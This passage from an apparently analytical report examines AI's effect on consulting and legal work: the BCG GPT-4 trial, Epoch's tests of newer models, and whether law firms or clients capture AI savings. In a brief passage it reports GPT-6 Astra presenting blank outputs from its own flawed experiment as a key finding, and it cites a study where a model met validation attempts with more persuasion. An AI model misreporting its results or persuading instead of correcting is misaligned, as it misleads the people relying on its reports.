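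BCG also reports that the ideas of consultants with GPT-4 were 41% less diverse than those of the control group, and that editing the model's drafts hardly restored the variety. A grader or client who sees one answer at a time cannot detect this. The similarity matters in consulting because clients often want a strategy that their competitors don't have. If rival companies hire consultants who all put similar questions to the same model, each company may get a better report, but the advice may lose some of its commercial value.

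Consultants whose answers differed more from GPT-4's draft tended to get lower grades. Each 10% of difference was associated with a drop of about 17 percentile points in the quality ranking. This is only a correlation, and some consultants may have edited heavily because their draft was poor. If editing did cause the lower grades, firms could have consultants check the draft and otherwise leave it alone, which could save more time on such tasks than the trial measured.

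### The brand case

In the other assignment, the chief executive of a company called Kleding had to choose which of three brands, for men, women or children, had the best prospects for growth. Participants had a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but interpreting it correctly required details from the interviews. When given the instructions and all the documents, GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion on its first attempt.

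Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60.0% of those given GPT-4 and training. The average drop is 19 percentage points, or 23% of the control group's success rate, which is why both figures are cited.

The lower score after training is odd, because the trainers had shown participants an example of GPT-4 failing at this kind of reasoning and warned them not to rely on it. BCG suggests that the training made people overconfident about using GPT-4. The difference between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level, so it might also be chance, but there is no sign that the warning helped.

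Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between the two kinds of task a jagged technological frontier. AI improves people's work on tasks inside the frontier and worsens it on tasks outside. The frontier is jagged because tasks that look equally hard to a consultant, even steps in the same project, can fall on opposite sides of it. It also shifts with each new model.

Experience of the work is therefore a poor guide to where AI will fail. A partner who gives a task to a junior colleague can roughly judge what the junior can do, because people who can do a hard analysis can usually do easier ones too. That inference is much less reliable with AI. Good results on similar tasks may even make matters worse by leading people to trust the tool.

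The 19-point drop measures how much accuracy falls when AI gives a bad answer, not how often AI gives one. The experiment had only one task outside the frontier, and the researchers designed it so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. If one task in ten were like the brand case, and AI left accuracy on the others unchanged, the overall error rate would rise by about two points. The shoe launch was just as selective in AI's favor, so its 32% is not an average for consulting work either.

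### Why a convincing error costs so much

A second set of graders, who did not know which brand was the right one, marked the brand recommendations for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. They gave consultants with GPT-4 alone marks 18% higher than those without AI, and consultants with both GPT-4 and training marks 25% higher.

The preference held for wrong answers too. Consultants who got the case right without AI scored 6.0 on average. Those who got it wrong with AI scored roughly 6.8 to 7.1, estimated by adding the measured effect of AI to the average for wrong answers without it. The estimate is rough because only about 20 people in the control group chose the wrong brand. Still, a reader going by presentation alone would probably have preferred the wrong recommendation written with AI to the right one written without it.

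Consulting is a credence service, meaning its quality is hard to judge even after buying it, so presentation is often most of what the client can judge. A client who invests in one of three brands learns how that brand performs, but not how the other two would have done with the same money.

AI users finished the case about nine minutes sooner on average, which is worth about $76 if a consultant's time costs $500 an hour, but they were 19 percentage points more likely to make a wrong recommendation. Using AI on this case therefore loses money if a wrong recommendation costs more than about $400 ($76 divided by 0.19). A wrong recommendation would cost far more than that for a company deciding where to invest.

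On a fixed-price project, the firm keeps the nine minutes saved, while the client bears most of the loss. Careful checking would protect the client, but it uses up some of the time saved and barely changes how the report looks. A firm that checks thoroughly therefore has higher costs than a careless rival and little visible advantage, at least until one of the rival's mistakes becomes public.

Checking a model's output may also be harder than it sounds. Many participants told the firm afterwards that they had found GPT-4's reasoning very convincing, although the model had written the reasons after making its recommendation. Dell'Acqua and colleagues cite a follow-up paper, led by Steven Randazzo and from the same research group, in which professionals tried to validate a model's output and the model responded with more persuasion. Asking the model whether it is sure may make a consultant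 more confident without making the answer more accurate.

### Did the weaker consultants gain more?

The trial's best-known result is that AI helped weaker consultants most. In the 2023 account, consultants in the lower half on the baseline task improved by 43% and those in the upper half by 17%. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) gives the published figures as 31% and 11%. Many have taken the larger gains for weaker consultants as evidence of skill compression.

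Regression to the mean may affect this comparison, as it may have affected the law students' results. It includes only consultants who had AI and divides them into lower and upper halves by a single baseline score. The same split in the control group would show how much the gap would have narrowed without AI, but the article's breakdown omits the control group.

Judging by other numbers in the article, luck could matter a great deal. Across all three groups, consultants who scored one point higher on the baseline task scored only 0.17 points higher on the shoe launch. Suppose this link was equally weak with and without AI, and the two halves averaged 4.00 and 4.86 on the baseline. The gap of 0.86 between them would then shrink to 0.15 on the shoe launch even without AI. If AI raised everyone's score by the same amount, the lower half might average 5.24 and the upper half 5.39. Those gains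 of 31% and 11% over the baseline would match the published figures without any skill compression.

However, the 0.17 is an average, so it could also come from a fairly strong link between the two scores in the control group and none among AI users, which would be real skill compression. The published results fit both explanations.

The grades of consultants who used AI varied slightly more than those of the control group, which suggests that AI did not bring consultants closer together. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the grades spread around their average, was 0.45 without AI, 0.61 with GPT-4 and 0.52 with GPT-4 and training. Relative to the average grades, which were higher with AI, the spread was about the same as without it. BCG reported in 2023 that variation had fallen dramatically, but that claim compares the same people's grades on two different tasks.

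AI may have made consulting skill matter less, while adding new differences in how well consultants use AI. A second follow-up led by Randazzo sorts consultants into "centaurs", who divide the work between themselves and the model, "cyborgs", who work with it at every step, and "self-automators", who hand the work over. Clients can expect better work on tasks like the shoe launch from a consultant with AI, but they still have reason to care which consultant they hire.

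Studies of other occupations differ on who gains most from AI. In one that Dell'Acqua and colleagues discuss, less skilled customer support agents gained a lot and the most skilled gained almost nothing. In a trial with small business owners in Kenya, AI advice helped the stronger performers, while the weaker ones did worse. One possible reason is that the support agents received suggested answers to fairly standard questions, whereas the Kenyan owners had to judge which advice suited their business.

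### The frontier in late 2026

The trial used the April 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models would probably solve the brand case. Ethan Mollick, one of the trial's researchers, argues that AI's abilities are still uneven but that its weaknesses have changed. He writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the remaining gaps in Anthropic's newest model are mostly in taste and judgment, and no longer in simple errors or invented facts.

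Mollick gave Claude Fable 5.2 an assignment much like the shoe launch, to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople about park and water projects before they go out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce sample issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed to get this work from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester.

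For another assignment, the model built a website recreating a famous literature course. Mollick found no major errors, but the first version was dull and the second was childish. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but did not identify any of them unprompted. These are one expert's informal tests, without a comparison group.

Formal tests produce similar results. The agent benchmark in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* uses management consulting, corporate law and investment banking tasks that take professionals several hours and involve ordinary office software. The leading model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 75.5%, plus or minus 4.7 points. Benchmarks like this tend to use tasks that a fixed marking scheme can grade, which are also the easiest for AI companies to train for.

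Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to avoid this bias by testing models on its own staff's work, such as analysing data, designing charts and planning research. The graders applied the standards that an employee's work has to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October 2026 the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but the group would have rejected or revised every piece of their work in the test if a person had submitted it.

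One failure in that round resembles the brand case. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the write-up would have no obvious reason to doubt the finding.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results from the following month, with newer models. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 came closest with an average of 82%, 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and had trouble picking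 out the most important findings.

The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is discouraging for any firm that hopes to save on checking by having one AI system review another's work. The 17-point difference between two models with similar benchmark results means that a firm that chooses a tool by its published scores could easily pick the worse one for its own work.

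Epoch is a small research organisation, and its tasks overlap only partly with consulting. Epoch also tested AI working alone, whereas the consultants in the trial could correct what GPT-4 wrote. Work that meets 82% of the requirements may still save an expert a lot of time if the expert can quickly find the other 18%. The saving can be much larger once a model's work is acceptable without correction. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and the group now partly automates that step.

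### The legal and consulting trials together

The trials agree most on speed. The law students saved 12% to 37% of their time on nearly every assignment, and the consultants saved about 25% on the shoe launch. On the brand case, where AI misled many of them, the consultants saved 24%. A firm that tracks only hours would have rated the two consulting assignments almost equally successful.

How consultants use the time they save depends on how they work and charge. Consultants at the firm in the trial have little reason to finish early, because the hours they spend don't affect their performance reviews as long as the work meets its deadline. Their clients are more likely to get extra analysis than a lower price.

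The evidence on quality is more mixed. AI improved presentation in both professions, but its effect on correctness depended on the task and the tool. Newer models make fewer plain mistakes, so repeating these trials with them would probably show larger gains in accuracy.

The evidence that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong professionals is thinner than commonly thought. The 2023 legal trial and the consulting trial both relied on noisy baselines, so the patent trial is the best support for it. A firm or client that wants to pay less for experience should rely on the patent trial, not on the consulting trial's gains of 43% for weaker consultants and 17% for stronger ones.

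The consulting trial, like the Minnesota trials, tested junior people on junior work. The time saved in all three was therefore that of salaried staff, whose hours produce much of the partners' profit.

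## The case that firms keep the gains

The argument that law firms will keep most of the gain starts from the premise that clients are buying an outcome. A company defending a large lawsuit wants to win or settle on good terms, and hours are only how the firm bills. If AI lets the firm reach the same outcome in fewer hours, the outcome is still worth as much to the client, so the firm has room to raise its hourly rate.

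Justin Daniels, a lawyer at Baker Donelson, and Linda Orton, a consultant to law firms, argue in Bloomberg Government's *AI's Promise for Clients Isn't Lower Bills, It's Better Outcomes* (2026) that firms should keep part of the gains. They write that AI amplifies "rare human judgment on complex matters" and that the firm should capture the premium for that judgment. They suggest charging for outcomes, for access to the lawyer, or for the firm's own AI workflows. On repetitive work, they expect much of the value to go to clients.

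In their main example, however, the client captured the gains. Daniels used AI to draft a library of contract clauses for a company that sells AI agents in a heavily regulated industry. The work took a fraction of the usual time and, in Daniels's view, covered more issues than it would have without AI. The client paid a smaller bill, so it got both the time saving and the better work. Daniels and Orton call this a communication problem. A fixed fee agreed in advance would also have solved it for the firm.

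### What clients pay a premium firm for

The view is most plausible for premium firms, the high-priced firms that clients choose for reputation, judgment or relationships. Zhang and colleagues, whose November 2026 paper contains the most detailed model of how AI affects these firms' prices, express the client's choice as a comparison. The client hires the premium firm if

value at stake × improvement in the chance of success + value of the relationship ≥ difference in price

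Suppose a client has $100 million at stake and a premium firm improves the chance of success by one percentage point, which is worth $1 million. If the premium firm charges $1,000 an hour and a cheaper firm charges $600, the client is better off with the premium firm unless the matter takes more than 2,500 hours. With $200,000 at stake, the same improvement is worth $2,000, which covers the difference in rates for only five hours. A general counsel who chooses the cheaper firm for the large case and loses will also have trouble explaining the choice to the board.

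A firm's relationship with a client is valuable in itself, because a firm that has handled a company's deals for a decade knows the company's contracts and directors. Some of that knowledge stays with the firm when lawyers leave. According to Thomson Reuters, fewer than a third of partners who change firms bring their entire team and all their clients.

Clients cannot observe a one-point difference in the chance of winning, so they rely on reputation. A cheaper firm therefore has difficulty proving that it is just as good, and clients may pay for a difference that doesn't exist. In Thomson Reuters' interviews, one buyer in four had never found an expensive firm that delivered excellent value. Clients have also put little direct pressure on firms over AI. In two 2025 surveys that Thomson Reuters cites, more than 80% of senior in-house lawyers did not require their outside firms to use AI.

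However, reputation protects a premium firm mainly from cheaper firms. A company with a billion-dollar lawsuit can usually choose among several firms with excellent reputations. If AI lowers costs at all of them, they could undercut one another. Firms will keep the gain only if clients are reluctant to switch even between firms of similar standing, or if the firms avoid competing on price.

### How a rival's AI can raise the premium firm's price

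Zhang and colleagues' model gives a different reason for high prices. In it, a premium firm may raise its price because AI has made its cheaper rivals better. (Their employer, micro1, publishes legal AI benchmarks, but the pricing model and the revenue figures don't depend on them.)

In the model, the client first decides, matter by matter, whether its lawyers may use AI. Using AI gives the client a fixed benefit but risks errors or leaked information, and the expected loss grows with the value at stake. If the benefit is $10,000 and the client thinks AI adds a 0.1% chance of losing everything at stake, the client forbids AI on any matter worth more than $10 million. Zhang and colleagues call a matter "restricted" if the client forbids AI and "flexible" if the client allows it.

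They then assume that clients are less sensitive to price on restricted work. If the sensitivities are 1 per $1,000 for restricted work and 4 per $1,000 for flexible work, the premium firm loses about 1% of its restricted hours and 4% of its flexible hours when it raises its hourly price by $10.

The firm charges one price for both kinds of work and wants the price that earns the most profit. Say it currently sells 100 hours of each. Raising the price by $1 brings in $200 more on those 200 hours, but drives away 0.1 restricted hours and 0.4 flexible hours, half an hour in all. The firm should keep raising its price until losing half an hour costs it $200. That happens when its markup, the price minus the cost of an hour, is $400. In general,

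markup = (restricted hours + flexible hours) / (1 × restricted hours + 4 × flexible hours), in thousands of dollars

If the cheaper rivals adopt AI and the premium firm does not, the rivals' service improves only on flexible matters, so they win mostly flexible work. If the premium firm is left with, say, 50 flexible hours and 100 restricted ones, raising its hourly rate by $1 brings in $150 and loses it 0.3 hours of work. The best markup is now $150 divided by 0.3, or $500. The firm charges more because its remaining clients are, on average, less sensitive to price.

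Economists have found something similar with medicines. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Richard Frank and David Salkever on why the price of a brand-name drug can rise when cheap generic copies appear. Patients who care about price switch to the generic, and the manufacturer raises the price for those who stay with the brand.

But the premium firm is worse off at the higher price. With 100 hours of each kind and a markup of $400, it makes $80,000. If it loses enough flexible work for the best markup to reach $500, it is left with about 90 restricted hours and 45 flexible ones, since the higher price drives away some of each, and it makes about $68,000. If it had kept the markup at $400, it would have made about $67,000, so raising the price recovers very little of the loss. The whole market would need to grow by about 18% for the firm to make $80,000 again.

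The restricted clients now pay $100 more for work done without AI, because AI has changed what other firms can offer. The firm has not captured a productivity gain from these clients, since their work has not become more productive.

The price increase depends on several assumptions:

- Restricted work must be less sensitive to price. Zhang and colleagues state this as an extra assumption and say that the link between willingness to pay and a ban on AI still needs testing.
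- The firm must charge everyone the same price. If it could set separate prices, its best markups would be $1,000 on restricted work and $250 on flexible work, and the rivals' AI would change neither.
- The rivals' fee and the total amount of outsourced work stay fixed.
- There is only one premium firm. Competition between several of them would make each one's restricted clients more sensitive to price and reduce the markup.

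### When the premium firm adopts AI too

If the premium firm also uses AI, its price may fall. AI makes flexible work more profitable by lowering its cost, so the firm has a reason to cut its price to win more of that work. Suppose the firm sells 100 restricted and 100 flexible hours, AI saves it $100 on each flexible hour, and the rivals' service has not changed. The firm then earns the most by cutting its price by about $126 an hour. It sells about 113 restricted hours and 165 flexible ones, and its profit rises from $80,000 to about $93,000, before the cost of the tools. Clients who forbid AI also get the lower price, because the firm charges everyone the same.

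If the premium firm and its rivals both adopt AI, and clients value the improvements in service equally, the improvements don't affect which firm a client chooses. Only the premium firm's cost saving then affects the price, which falls by the same $126. The price rises only if the rivals' service improves by more than the premium firm's, and by enough to outweigh the premium firm's cost saving.

When rivals adopt AI, the premium firm's price therefore rises and its profit falls, and the reverse happens when it adopts AI itself. No combination of the two kinds of adoption raises both price and profit, as long as the size of the market, the rivals' fee and the firm's other costs stay the same. Firms whose rates and profits are both rising must also be benefiting from something else, most likely growing demand.

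### Rates, hours and profits in 2025 and 2026

Rates and profits at American law firms are rising. Thomson Reuters found that the average firm raised its worked rates by 7.3% in 2025 and that average profit rose 13%. Revenue at the Am Law 100 rose 13.0%, while billable hours rose 0.1% at the 50 of those firms in Thomson Reuters' sample.

Citi and Wells Fargo, which both survey law firms, found similar growth. Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Eye Mergers Amid Modest Demand, Citi Finds* (2025) covers Citi's survey of more than 200 firms. ABA Journal's *Revenue, billing rates and demand all up at law firms in 2025* covers Wells Fargo's survey, which also found that billing rates were the main source of growth. For the end of 2025, Thomson Reuters' *2025 Q4 Law Firm Financial Index* (2026) reports rates and hours, and Reuters' *U.S. law firm profits leapt in 2025, but 'warning signs' loom* reports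 profit. The 2026 figures come from Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Financial Index* (2026) for the first quarter and LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026), which reports Wells Fargo's data.

| Period | Data from | Rates | Hours | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, average firm | Thomson Reuters | +7.3% | +1.9% | | +13% |
| 2025, Am Law 100 | Zhang and colleagues | +9.3% | +0.1% | +13.0% | |
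| January to September 2025 | Citi | +9.6% | +1.9% | +11.3% | |
| 2025 | Wells Fargo | | | +12.6% | |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Thomson Reuters | +7.1% | +3.3% | | +14.1% |
| First quarter of 2026 | Thomson Reuters | +7.0% | +2.7% | | |
| First half of 2026 | Wells Fargo | | +4.8% | +12.4% | |

*Change from a year earlier. Thomson Reuters' rates are worked rates. Its hours for 2025 run to November.*

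The row for the Am Law 100 combines different groups of firms. The revenue figure covers all 100 firms, including their foreign offices and fixed fees, while the rates and hours come from the 50 American firms that report to Thomson Reuters. A 9.3% rise in rates and a 0.1% rise in hours would produce revenue growth of about 9.4%, so more than three points of the growth in the table come from something else. Citi's figures come from a single survey and are more consistent with each other. In that survey, rates account for about five sixths of revenue growth.

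The most expensive firms have gained most. Since 2019, profit per lawyer has grown 53.7% in the Am Law 100, 39.0% in the next hundred firms and 25.5% at midsize firms, according to Thomson Reuters. Midsize firms only returned to their 2021 peak in 2025. The gap in rates widened in the first quarter of 2026, when the Am Law 100 raised worked rates by 9.8%, and the largest firms among them by more than 12%, while rate growth at midsize firms slowed from 6.0% to 5.3%.

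British firms show a similar split. *LB100 results so far* (Ryan, 2026) reports that national and regional firms had the fastest revenue growth but that international firms were pulling further ahead in profit per equity partner. The accounting firm PwC also found a widening gap between the ten largest British firms and the rest of the top hundred, according to *Top 10 march on but clouds on horizon for other big firms* (Rose, 2026).

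Growth continued through 2026. ABA Journal's *Surge in BigLaw's first-quarter revenues, new Wells Fargo data shows* reports that large American firms' revenue was 13.1% higher in the first quarter than a year earlier. The Thomson Reuters Institute reports that in the second quarter, profit per lawyer grew faster than revenue per lawyer at both large and midsize firms, and demand was on course for its strongest year since 2021. Zhang and colleagues' third-quarter figures cover only hours. They show that demand for litigation and employment work was still strong, tax work had recovered, and intellectual property was roughly flat.

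Firms have not yet collected all of this money. LawFuel reports that in the first half of 2026, the value of work that clients had yet to pay for rose 17.7%, faster than revenue, and firms took 5% longer to collect. Firms may have to write off some of that work. Their costs are rising too, with overheads in the first quarter 8.3% higher than a year earlier and pay for lawyers and other fee earners increasing.

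### How much of this could be AI?

Demand for legal work surged in 2025 for reasons that have little to do with AI tools. Tariffs, trade disputes and the restructuring of the federal government led companies to consult their lawyers, according to Thomson Reuters. In the third quarter, hours rose 3.9%, compared with an average of 0.6% a quarter since 2010. Work on deals and work on disputes grew together, which usually happens only in periods of upheaval. When demand rises and firms cannot quickly hire enough experienced lawyers, rates rise whether or not anyone uses AI.

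The AI boom contributed to demand for lawyers in 2026, mostly through work on AI investment. According to LawFuel, a meaningful part of firms' work in the first half of the year was connected to such investment, including developing data centres and raising money for them. A firm that bills 3,000 hours on financing a data centre benefits from AI much as a construction company does, and that income is not evidence of who captures the time saved in drafting the loan agreement.

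Demand has also been hard to predict. In January 2026, Thomson Reuters forecast that hours would be shrinking slightly by the middle of the year, but they were still growing strongly then. If demand weakens, firms will find it harder to pass on large rate increases, so the next downturn will test their pricing power better than the boom has.

Higher billing rates were also the main source of law firms' revenue growth before generative AI. In the first nine months of 2019, they accounted for 4.7 percentage points of the firms' 5.1% growth, according to Citi data in Above the Law's *Biglaw celebrates solid revenue before the bottom falls out* (2019). This share, more than nine tenths, was larger than in 2025. Revenue growth with little growth in hours is therefore not by itself a sign of AI.

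For years firms raised worked rates by about one percentage point more than inflation. In 2022 inflation exceeded their increases, and they have raised rates much faster since. With inflation near 3% in 2025, the old margin would have meant a rise of about 4%. The average firm's increase was roughly three points above that, and the Am Law 100's was roughly five. AI might account for some of the difference, but so might strong demand and an attempt to catch up with inflation after 2022. The Thomson Reuters Institute dates the current acceleration to 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.

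Changes in the mix of work also raise average rates. The largest firms are concentrating on deals for private equity funds, which pay some of the highest fees. A firm that drops a $700-an-hour employment practice and adds a $1,500-an-hour buyout practice reports a large rise in its average rate, even if no client pays more for the same work. Some partners who leave these firms join smaller ones and raise the average there too, because they charge more than their new colleagues. The average price clients paid for an hour of legal work fell in 2025, even though the average firm's rate rose 7.3%, because work moved to cheaper firms.

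The pricing model illustrates how large this effect could be. If a firm charges a markup of $1,000 on restricted work and $250 on flexible work, and does equal amounts of each, its average markup is $625. If it then loses half its flexible work, the average rises to $750, a 20% increase, even though no client's price has changed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this change in the mix of work would look the same in average rates as a real increase in the price of comparable work.

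In the second quarter of 2026, associates and non-equity partners worked more hours while equity partners, who usually charge the most, worked fewer. That shift in the mix of lawyers would by itself have lowered the average rate, so it does not explain that quarter's increase.

Firms seldom cite AI to justify their rate increases. Thomson Reuters reports that their leaders worry about proving they are still worth their current rates, and it describes the idea of charging more because of AI as "more marketing hype than a legitimate strategy". A firm could still be capturing AI gains without saying so, since telling clients that a brief now takes half the time would weaken its position in rate negotiations.

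### What flat hours can hide

The strongest evidence that firms keep the gains would be that legal matters take less time while clients pay the same for them. The 2025 figures for the Am Law 100 neither confirm nor rule this out, because they count hours rather than matters.

Flat total hours and a 9.3% rise in worked rates are consistent with two very different scenarios. In the first, these firms handled 10% more matters in 2025 and each took 9% less time. The average bill per matter would hardly change, and the firms would be keeping almost the whole time saving. In the second, the firms handled the same number of matters and each took as long as before. Clients would be paying 9.3% more for the same work, and AI would have nothing to do with the increase.

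Rate increases could be large enough to make the first scenario possible. A 9.3% increase followed by one of 9.8%, the Am Law 100's latest annual increase, would raise rates by 20% in total. The bill for a matter would then stay the same if its hours fell by 17%, close to the 19% drop in total time in the first Minnesota trial. But part of any rate increase only offsets inflation, and the trial covered a few junior drafting tasks.

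Differences between practices could help separate the two scenarios. If AI is reducing the time per matter, hours should grow more slowly in practices where AI performs best. Zhang and colleagues compared hours at large firms with AI's scores on Harvey's legal benchmark. By 2025, hours were 4% to 15% below their 2019 level in tax and patent practices, where AI scores relatively well, and 6% to 9% above it in corporate, litigation and employment work.

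However, much of that gap already existed in 2022. AI's scores correlate only weakly with the change in hours since then (a rank correlation of −0.36), and with only eight practices, that could easily be chance. Faster work can also fail to show up in these figures if lower costs bring in more matters.

No study has yet isolated AI's share of the rise in rates or profits. To do so, a study would need to compare bills for the same kind of matter before and after firms adopted AI, ideally at firms that adopted it at different times. Companies that process legal invoices have these bills, but they would also need to know which firms used AI on which matters.

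### Which firms use AI most

The available evidence suggests that the firms that use AI most do not earn the most per lawyer, as they might be expected to if AI were behind premium firms' profits. The careers guide Chambers Associate sorted 64 large firms into four tiers by how well they had integrated AI, and Zhang and colleagues matched 41 of them to their 2024 accounts.

| AI integration tier | Firms | Revenue per lawyer | Profit per equity partner | Average number of lawyers |
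|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 10 | $1.30 million | $3.40 million | 2,030 |
| Excellent | 15 | $1.39 million | $3.78 million | 1,652 |
| Strong | 25 | $1.51 million | $3.50 million | 1,155 |
| Endorsed | 14 | $1.61 million | $4.82 million | 1,410 |

*The number of firms covers the whole survey. The financial averages cover firms with available accounts.*

Firms in the top tier for AI integration bring in about a fifth less revenue per lawyer than those in the bottom tier. The correlation between weaker integration and higher revenue per lawyer is modest, at 0.32, but statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that firms whose clients could easily go elsewhere have a more urgent reason to cut costs. If clients forbid AI on their most valuable matters, the firms that handle those matters also have less opportunity to use it.

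Size is another possible explanation. Firms in the top tier are the largest on average, with about 2,000 lawyers, and very large firms may have bigger technology budgets and more offices in cities where rates are lower. The tiers also reflect associates' opinions of their own firms, which may not match how much work AI does there. And the comparison includes only large firms. Across the wider market, Am Law 100 firms increased their spending per lawyer on technology and knowledge management by 8.4% in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 6.2% at midsize firms.

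The accounts are from 2024 and the survey ran from August 2025 to January 2026, so the comparison cannot show whether AI later raised profits at the firms that adopted it most. It does suggest that the highest earners did not need to lead in AI to earn what they did. Their reputation and client relationships already supported high prices, and may also let them keep future savings from AI. But the recent growth in their profits is weak evidence that they are already keeping such savings.

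## The case that clients receive the gains

If AI lowers the cost of legal work at every firm, rivals can undercut any firm that keeps charging its old price. Competition should then push the price of a matter down towards the cost of producing it, so that clients receive the saving.

Prices can take time to adjust, so record law firm profits in 2025 don't refute the view that clients receive the gains from AI. Many clients agree to rates a year at a time, and the largest clients seem to have started asking for AI savings only recently.

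A client that thinks its law firm is keeping too much of the gains from AI can bargain, move the work to a cheaper firm or give it to its own employees. An individual can also go to court without a lawyer. These options matter even to clients who never use them, because a firm has to consider them when it sets its price.

The economist Luis Garicano argues that AI may erode specialists' cost advantage and shift production towards client organizations, according to Zhang and colleagues' summary. His paper, *The Vanishing Advantage of Specialization*, is on the programme of Brookings' September conference on economic activity (Brookings, 2026). A law firm learns merger law once and uses the knowledge for dozens of clients, while a company that does one merger a decade would have to learn it for a single use. If AI makes the knowledge cheap to acquire, spreading its cost over many clients saves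 much less.

### Bargaining over the bill

In early September 2026, Kaye Wiggins and Joshua Franklin reported in the Financial Times that Wall Street banks were pressing large law firms to cut their fees because of AI. Marginal Revolution's *And it begins…(a good start…)* (2026) quotes part of their article, and HCAMag's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* gives a fuller account.

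Goldman Sachs has asked its law firms to disclose how much time AI saves them and expects a share of the savings. Citigroup has begun asking firms to bid for work and to say in their bids how much they are saving. Its global head of legal, Adam Meshel, told the Financial Times that "our expectation is for costs to come down significantly per transaction". Morgan Stanley plans to put most of its outside legal work through competitive bidding and alternative arrangements, such as fixed fees, by the end of 2026.

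Asking firms for disclosure responds directly to the credence problem, but firms may not know how much time AI saves them. Thomson Reuters reports that Sergey Polak, who runs technology innovation at the law firm Ropes & Gray, described current measurement of the return on AI as closer to conventional wisdom than to hard evidence. A firm that does know has a reason to understate the savings.

Competitive bidding depends much less on what firms disclose. A bank that receives three fixed prices for the same loan agreement can compare them without knowing how many hours each firm expects to spend. Morgan Stanley's plan therefore looks more likely to lower bills than Goldman's questions, as long as the bank can tell if the winner skimps on the work.

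Other big clients are making similar requests. A restructuring partner told the financial news service 9fin that the subject is "in almost every pitch I see". The same report describes the requests as early and hard to quantify. Gretta Rusanow, who heads Citi's advisory services for law firms, told the Financial Times that firms had not yet made a formal, firm-wide shift towards alternative fees. She expects fixed fees for routine work and hourly billing for complex work.

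Before clients come out ahead, savings from AI have to offset several years of rate increases. Associates at the largest American firms now charge an average of $798 an hour, 33% more than in 2023, according to figures reported in HCAMag from Persuit, which makes software that companies use to collect bids from law firms. At the 2023 average of about $600, 20 associate hours cost $12,000, which now buys only 15. AI therefore has to cut hours by about a quarter just to bring a client's bill back to its 2023 level, ignoring inflation.

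A client can get a bigger discount and still pay a higher price. According to Thomson Reuters, the 200 largest American firms have been raising their standard rates faster than their worked rates, the rates clients actually pay. If a firm raises its standard rate from $1,000 to $1,120 and its worked rate from $900 to $988, the discount grows from 10% to almost 12%. The client's lawyers can report a better deal to their boss even though the company is paying 9.8% more.

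Surveys show more interest in new pricing than actual change, and most come from companies with something to sell:

- BigHand, which sells management software to law firms, found that nearly half of respondents saw growing demand for matter budgets and alternative fees, according to Best Law Firms' *Clients Want the AI Future Now. Are Firms Dragging Their Feet?* Most firms were still cautious about new pricing, particularly for complex work.
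- Best Law Firms, which publishes rankings, found in its own survey that more than 70% of firms offer alternative fees. Offering them is easy. In LexisNexis's invoice data they average only 8.3%.
- LexisNexis, which sells AI tools to lawyers, found that 55% of lawyers expect AI to change how firms bill, according to LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026).

None of these surveys measured how much less a client paid for the same work because of AI.

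Clients also make demands that raise the cost of the work. The Positive Group, a consultancy on psychology and behaviour change, interviewed 16 law firm leaders for a study covered by Legal Futures. The leaders said clients want AI to lower their costs but also want more human oversight because they worry about AI. If a lawyer spends two of the six hours saved on extra checks, only four are left to bargain over.

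The three banks are also far from typical clients. They buy a great deal of legal work, have large legal departments of their own and can credibly threaten to go elsewhere. A company that hires a law firm twice a year has much less leverage. It may still benefit if the banks' pressure changes how firms price all their work, but firms can instead give their biggest clients a special deal and charge everyone else as before.

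### Switching to a cheaper firm

A client who cannot get a lower price from its current firm may get one from another. Standard rates are above $1,000 an hour at the Am Law 100 and around $600 elsewhere. Moving a 20-hour matter from a firm charging $1,000 an hour to one charging $600 cuts the bill from $20,000 to $12,000. If the client stayed and AI cut the hours by 30%, the bill would be $14,000, even if the firm passed on the whole saving.

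In the second half of 2025, demand grew by nearly 5% for midsize firms but by less than 2% for the Am Law 100, according to Thomson Reuters' *The economics of legal work in a $1,000 rate environment*. That was the widest gap between the top and bottom of the market since the global financial crisis. Clients had a strong motive to economise, as nearly 90% of general counsel said limited resources were holding their departments back. Cheaper firms have also been hiring faster. Since January 2023, headcount has grown by more than 6% at the average midsize firm and nearly 8% in the second hundred of the Am Law ranking, compared with 3% in the top hundred.

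Thomson Reuters also credits this movement with the fall in what clients paid per hour in 2025, a year when firms raised their rates by 7.3%. The shift between large and midsize firms looks much too small for that. If clients split their hours evenly between firms charging $1,000 an hour and firms charging $600, they pay an average of $800. If hours then grow 2% at the expensive firms and 5% at the cheaper ones, and every rate rises 7.3%, the average rises to about $855. It would stay at $800 only if the expensive firms' share of hours fell from 50% to about 36% in one year. Clients must have saved in other ways too, perhaps by using more junior lawyers or firms outside these two groups.

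It is also unclear how much of the movement is due to AI. Companies were dividing their legal work among cheaper suppliers long before 2022, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and generative AI did not exist the last time the gap was this wide. AI would be responsible if it had made cheaper firms good enough for work that clients used to send to expensive ones. Thomson Reuters says that many midsize firms are using technology to narrow the difference in capability, but it has no measure of their progress. Clients who stay with premium firms may not benefit, since those firms may raise their markups as price-conscious clients leave.

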